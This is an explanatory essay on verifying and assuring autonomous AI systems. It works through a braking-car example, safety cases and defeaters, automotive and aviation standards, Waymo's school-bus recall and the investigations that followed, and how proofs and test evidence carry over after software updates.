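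Dalrymple and colleagues list self-driving cars among their applications, so the braking car is a fair test. Suppose engineers know only that its brakes deliver between 5 and 9 m/s² and that its speed is 15 m/s to within 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, it travels at 15.5 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s², and needs 15.5²/(2 × 5) = 24.0 m to stop. Adding 0.8 m for the distance travelled between frames and 2.25 m for the network's over-reading gives 27.1 m. A car that brakes at a reading of 28 m is therefore safe for every combination of these values. Ammann is right, on this part of the task, that the engineers don't need a complete theory of tyres or the exact starting speed.

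A backup controller also answers Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. At every frame, the verifier can check whether the car could still stop if it started braking one frame later. If it couldn't, the backup controller brakes immediately. Each proof covers only a fraction of a second, but as long as its assumptions hold, a car that is safe in one frame will also be safe in the next.

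As with safe following distances, the conservative approach becomes restrictive if the road may be icy. The car must allow 120 m to stop if its brakes may deliver only 1 m/s².

The defence fails on perception. The proof assumes that the network never overestimates distance by more than 2.25 m. On an open street, nobody can justify that limit for an overturned trailer, because the network may not detect the trailer at all. A model that allowed for missed detections would be accurate, but no braking rule could be proved safe in it. Dickson's conclusion therefore holds for the open street, but mainly because nobody can list what the street contains or how the network will respond to it, rather than because the physics is incomplete or the starting conditions are unmeasured.

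Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argues in a comment on Ammann's post that engineers should design systems so that proofs are possible. For a DNA synthesis machine, he would prove that it makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board, rather than try to prove that it can make nothing harmful. The equivalent for the car might be a shuttle behind a fence, travelling at 4 m/s, with a simple sensor that detects any solid object within 5 m. If its brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s², it stops within 1.6 m. A useful proof is plausible for this shuttle, but the shuttle can't replace a car on an open street.

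The disagreement is therefore largely about how much useful work people can move into such settings. Ammann names electrical grids, supply chains and secure software as good candidates. She considers the approach less suitable for problems that depend on the actions of individual people, and unpromising for chatbots. By that standard, a street with pedestrians is also a poor candidate, although it was on the original list. A sceptic in the comments complains that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but stress the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. This criticism is fair. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover, but the post gives no estimate.

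The shuttle's guarantee depends on working brakes and an intact fence, and checking both during operation shows whether the proof still applies. The same sceptic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is therefore the weaker one.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because a harmful plan has to work only once, along one path, while a guarantee has to cover every action the verifier might approve.

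### World models that agents learn

Ammann expected AI to speed up the writing of formal models and specifications, and LEAP is good evidence that it now can. LEAP contains small versions of all three components: physical laws with intervals, a goal, and a checker. When Ammann replied to the critics in early 2025, the British research funding agency ARIA was paying researchers, through its Safeguarded AI programme, to develop a language for world models. It is meant to represent both known probabilities and quantities to which the model assigns no probabilities.

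Another approach is to let the agent learn its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a learned black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale, because nobody can inspect its assumptions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for learned models that a verifier can analyse, but does not report a working system. In an unfamiliar situation, a language model would describe how the surroundings seem to work in a small program that a model checker such as PRISM can process. The checker would return any violations, the language model would revise the program, and the agent would act and collect more data.

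Such a model would need to do more than predict accurately. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a safety argument must account for what happens when conditions change, and a model can predict well from patterns that stop holding. For example, if drivers slow down in fog and therefore rarely crash in it, a model trained on their journeys could learn that fog is safe. It would then underestimate the crash risk for a car that kept its speed.

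Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot has mostly used the main corridor, and its world model predicts that a shortcut it has rarely taken is safe. But forklifts use the shortcut, and the robot has never seen them there. Delgrange wants the model to estimate its own reliability in each area, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. Counting the robot's earlier visits to each area would be enough to mark the shortcut. It would not help if forklifts later started using the main corridor, because the robot's thousands of visits there would all predate the change.

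## Accepting the system, and checking it again after changes

Somebody has to decide whether an agent may go into use, and decide again whenever the agent or its surroundings change. By then, the engineers of the braking car may have a proof about the controller, measured error rates, a count of test runs and a monitor. None of these alone shows that the car is acceptable, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

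### A safety case for the braking car

A safety case starts with one claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Suppose the claim is that on dry streets in daylight, at up to 15 m/s, the car fails to stop before a stationary obstacle in at most one approach in 100,000. A short case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
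|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if it never over-reads a distance by more than 2.25 m and brakes at 7.5 m/s² | The proof | The proof ignores delays, and a delay of 0.15 s uses up the whole margin |
| The network stays within 2.25 m | 300,000 independent test approaches without a larger error | Hardly any of the approaches had a low sun |
| The brakes deliver 7.5 m/s² | Brake tests and maintenance records | Worn tyres, or oil on the road |
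| The car notices when it leaves dry, daylit streets, and slows down | Tests of the domain monitor | The monitor uses the same camera that the glare has blinded |
| Every car runs the version that the engineers tested | Software records | An update last night |

The proof lets engineers answer a question about crashes by measuring distance errors, without crashing cars. The figure of 300,000 comes from the rule of three, since 3/300,000 is one in 100,000.

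Writing the case out also shows that the second sub-claim mistakenly uses up the whole allowance of one failure in 100,000, leaving nothing for worn tyres or a blinded monitor. With 600,000 clean approaches, the network would use only half the allowance. The doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the engineers are 95% sure of each of the five, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

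### Searching for defeaters

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't.

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious design flaws. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A robotaxi company with an excellent crash record could easily make the same assumption.

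One reply is to make the search for faults part of the argument. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, propose building confidence by listing defeaters and eliminating them one by one. A defeater can attack the car's second sub-claim in several ways:

- It can contradict the claim, as a recorded over-reading of 3 m would.
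- It can discredit the evidence. For example, the laser that measured the true distances may have been faulty.
- It can break the link between them. The 300,000 measurements may all be correct, but if engineers made them at noon, they do not support a claim about all daylight hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) build a similar search into their method, *Assurance 2.0*, so a reviewer can see which doubts, or defeaters, the developers considered, how they answered them and which ones they accepted. This is an improvement, but the same people may write both the case and the list of defeaters. Answering most of the listed defeaters means little if the list omits a serious one, so it helps to have outsiders add to the list and to reward them for finding defeaters the developers missed.

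### Trusting perception as little as possible

Most of the defeaters for the braking car concern perception. *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds an internal model of the world, and action, which relies on that model. Conventional software can usually check whether an action is safe given the model. The main remaining task is to show that the model matches the world.

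One proposal is to run perception partly in reverse. The system uses its model to predict the next sensor reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and its model places an obstacle 30 m ahead. The next reading, one frame later, should be 29.25 m. If it is 29.3 m, the error is small and the system updates the model as usual. A reading of 36 m is a surprise, which means that either perception has made a mistake or something in the world has changed, and a higher-level part of the system has to work out which.

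Checking readings against predictions would have been useful in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's history each time her classification changed. A system built around prediction would have had to treat those changes as unexpected. But such a system can miss a constant error. If the network overestimates every distance by 4 m, the readings are 34 m, 33.25 m and 32.5 m. Each matches its prediction exactly, so the error goes undetected and the car hits the obstacle.

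Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers this infeasible for machine learning. It therefore recommends trusting the learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can analyse, rather than trying to make the learned parts themselves trustworthy.

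The paper accepts that a car cannot avoid the second task entirely, because a guard also needs the positions of other vehicles, and finding them usually takes machine learning. To reduce dependence on any one network, it suggests using different kinds of sensors and software, several layers of defence, and small subdivisions of the design domain. This is sensible for a car because it relies least on the component that engineers understand least, provided that a single condition, such as glare, does not make all the layers fail together.

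### What the standards ask about unknown situations

Developers do not have complete freedom in making this argument. ISO 21448 is an international standard for cars that covers hazards arising without any broken part, such as a network that works as designed but misjudges distances in glare. UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products. In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, has published guidance on machine learning, and the United Nations has rules on automated driving that many countries apply. They treat unknown situations differently:

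| Document | What it asks for | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and show that the remaining risk meets a justified target | First edition, 2022 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that addresses long lists of possible hazards, plus measurements in use that can show a claim to be false | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 |
| EASA guidance | A defined operating domain for the learned component, data that cover it, and monitoring for inputs outside it | Second concept paper, 2024; proposed formal specifications, November 2025 |
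| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable | In force since 2021, extended to higher speeds in 2023 |

The overturned trailer shows how these approaches differ in practice. Under ISO 21448, developers should look for objects like it before release. Under UL 4600, they should also explain how they would find out after release that their cars were misjudging such objects. Under EASA's approach, the system should recognise that the image is outside its domain, which is easier to arrange in controlled airspace than on a street. Under the UN regulation, much depends on whether a competent and careful driver could have avoided the trailer. Most people would recognise a trailer lying across the road, so a gap in the training data would be a weak justification for hitting it.

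The UN has also been working on a regulation for automated driving in general. A working party agreed on a draft in January 2026, and its parent forum planned to vote on it in June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, run a safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform in use.

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 leave developers to justify how much remaining risk is acceptable. This is reasonable because a delivery robot and a lorry pose different dangers, but it also lets a company follow either standard carefully and still choose a weak safety target.

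Federal regulation in the United States relies more on action after release. Companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when it suspects a defect. Its investigation of how Waymo's vehicles drive around school buses shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has fixed a defect.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

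Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to an interaction between two features. The older feature made the cars avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

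Each feature sounds reasonable alone, but together they produced the kind of emergent behaviour that Zheng and colleagues describe. Any earlier evidence that the older feature was safe came from software that made different predictions.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then filed the recall on 10 December. It reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

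School districts had counted more violations than that. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported six more in Atlanta.

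According to the Austin letter, five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 videos end on 14 November. Those five violations therefore happened while Waymo was still installing the fix, and they do not show that the fix failed. The Atlanta count is harder to reconcile with the recall report, because it starts in May, three months before the August release. Unless all six cases came after that release, at least one had a different cause.

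Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours on school days. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session with seven of the district's buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

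The January case had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Perfectly repairing the fault with priority vehicles would not have prevented this. Education Week (2026) reports that the NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January. The NTSB's preliminary account also covers the other Austin incidents.

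On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, but that the total is confidential.

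Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

### What would have shown that the fix worked

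The Austin figures give a rough idea of how long a convincing trial would have taken, assuming the cars kept meeting stopped buses equally often. The old rate was 1.5 violations a week. By the rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all if they see no violations in the time the old rate would have produced three, which is two school weeks. To show a tenfold reduction, they would need 20 school weeks without a violation, a period in which the old rate would have produced 30. The violation on 11 December would have ended that trial within a month.

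By mid-January, School Transportation News put the district's total at 24, five more than in November. Allowing for holidays, those five came in roughly six school weeks, when the old rate would have produced about nine. If the fix had no effect, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer, so these counts are only weak evidence that it helped.

The "majority" in NHTSA's query is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix, and more than 30 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents over both periods, most would have come after the fix even if it had cut the rate by two-thirds. Still, a recall remedy is supposed to remove the defect, and Waymo's cars have continued to pass school buses, which is a reason to doubt that this remedy did.

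Waymo's statement about citations is more encouraging. At the old Austin rate, there would have been about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November. Receiving no citations in that time would be good evidence of a large improvement if every violation led to a citation, but weaker evidence if fewer than half did. The improvement might also come from later changes, so the lack of citations does not show that the November fix worked.

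Much better evidence would start with the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, as well as the software version in every incident, the test results and the rules for remote assistants. Engineers could then calculate a failure rate per encounter for each software version. A count of citations cannot show whether the cars commit one violation in 100 encounters or one in 100,000, and those rates call for very different responses.

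Comparing Waymo with human drivers also requires knowing how often each encounters a stopped school bus. Waymo accounts for very few of the more than 7,000 illegal passes that Austin's bus cameras record each year, but its cars are also a small part of the traffic. An assistant chief of the school police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). The cars share their software, so a fault in one is likely to be in the others, and a good fix should correct them all. This makes it more reasonable to treat the fleet as one driver, though still a little unfair.

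The causes need separate evidence. Engineers could have replayed every recorded violation in a simulator, including any that the August release did not explain, and varied the positions of the bus and the surrounding traffic. A few hours of testing with parked buses cannot replace this, because the fault depended on whether the software determined that the car was blocking someone. The engineers would also have had to test the remote assistants, for example by sending them recorded scenes with known answers. A safety case could have included the defeater "the car requests help and receives the wrong answer", which the software fix would not address.

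### What an update does to old proofs

The August release changed how an older feature behaved, and retraining a neural network can have similar side effects. Retraining may change every weight, so a proof about the old network may not hold for the new one. Redoing the whole proof can take a lot of work, but parts of the old one may still be useful.

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain bounds has output y = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). The proof that y never exceeds 0.6 needed one split, between negative and positive x. Suppose retraining changes the output to y = 1.05z₁ − z₂. The same split still works. If x is negative, y is 0. Otherwise y is at most 1.05x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.05x, which is at most 0.55 because x cannot exceed 1. The verifier has to recalculate the bounds but does not have to search for the split again.

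Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. Their tool keeps the tree of case splits from the old proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from the remaining tree. Compared with a verifier that started from scratch, it was on average 2.4 times as fast on difficult image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu.

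*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) instead bounds the difference between two similar networks. In the example, the new output exceeds the old one by 0.05z₁, which is at most 0.05. The old output never exceeded 0.5, so the new one never exceeds 0.55. Both methods work best when the change is small. If retraining had raised the first weight to 1.2, the output would reach 0.7 at x = 1, so the property would be false and neither method could prove it.

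Engineers can also design a proof so that retraining does not affect it. A proof that relies on a perception contract still holds after retraining, but engineers have to measure again whether the new network satisfies the contract. With the robot design FEARL, developers can replace the foundation model without changing the proof, as long as they don't change the small safety module. The new model may still make the robot less useful or lead it into situations that the proven property does not cover.

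### Regression tests and old mileage

A regression test repeats an earlier test on a new version to find out whether anything has got worse. Engineers need to compare the versions scenario by scenario, because a better total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old network fails 20 of 1,000 recorded scenarios and the new one fails 15. The new network may pass 15 of the scenarios the old one failed, but fail 10 that the old one passed. If those 10 involve children, the update could do more harm than good.

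Recorded scenarios also become less reliable when the new version acts differently. If it brakes half a second earlier, the rest of the recording shows the view from a car still moving at full speed. To continue the test, engineers need a simulator to generate the new views and evidence that the simulated images resemble real ones. Also, once developers have corrected a network repeatedly until it passes the same 1,000 scenarios, passing them is weaker evidence of how it will handle others.

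*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old version's mileage as evidence for the new version can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be better. An assessor therefore can't assume that reusing the old record is cautious just because the new version is at least as good.

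A small example shows why. Suppose the engineers think that the old version fails in either 1% or 10% of runs, with equal probability. They know that the update leaves a 1% rate unchanged and reduces a 10% rate to 3%. The new version then passes 100 runs in a row:

| Starting belief about the new version | Chance of the higher rate after 100 clean runs | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 10%, copied from the old version | Less than 0.01% | 1.0% |
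| 1% or 3%, allowing for the improvement | About 11% | 1.2% |

A system that fails in 10% of runs would almost never pass 100 in a row, so 100 clean runs practically rule it out. A system that fails in 3% of runs passes 100 in a row about one time in 20, so it remains a serious possibility. An update that can only help may have turned the first kind of system into the second. Engineers who reuse their belief from before the update therefore become too confident after the clean runs.

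Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence of safety. If the update changes only how the car parks, years of driving through intersections remain relevant, provided that engineers can show that the parking software affects nothing else. The school-bus fault, which came from a change to predictions about other road users, shows how hard that can be. A company could release an update to a few cars first and expand only as the evidence grows, but a small group of cars may take months to encounter enough unusual situations.

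### Agents that keep learning

An agent that learns while in use raises the same problem continuously. If a fleet of 3,000 cars drove two million miles a week and each car learned separately, each version would drive fewer than 700 miles a week, far too few to measure rare failures. The versions would also diverge over time, so nobody could safely combine their miles as evidence about a single system. EASA's 2024 guidance avoids the issue by covering only models that developers freeze before approval.

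Companies can still improve an agent with data from its use if they collect the data centrally, train a new version and test it before release. They could also let the agent learn only behind a fixed guard, as FEARL would allow. The guard would have to cover everything the agent might learn to do, and the guard's own perception would have to stay reliable.

Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. The FDA, the US medical regulator, issued guidance in December 2024 on how makers of AI devices can submit a plan that lists the intended changes and the tests each one must pass. A similar plan for the braking car might permit retraining on more photographs of low sun, provided that every new version passes a fresh set of approaches. This would save time on changes whose effects engineers understand. But the change that triggered the school-bus fault in August 2025 was an improvement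 to how a car predicts other road users, which would probably have looked routine on such a list.
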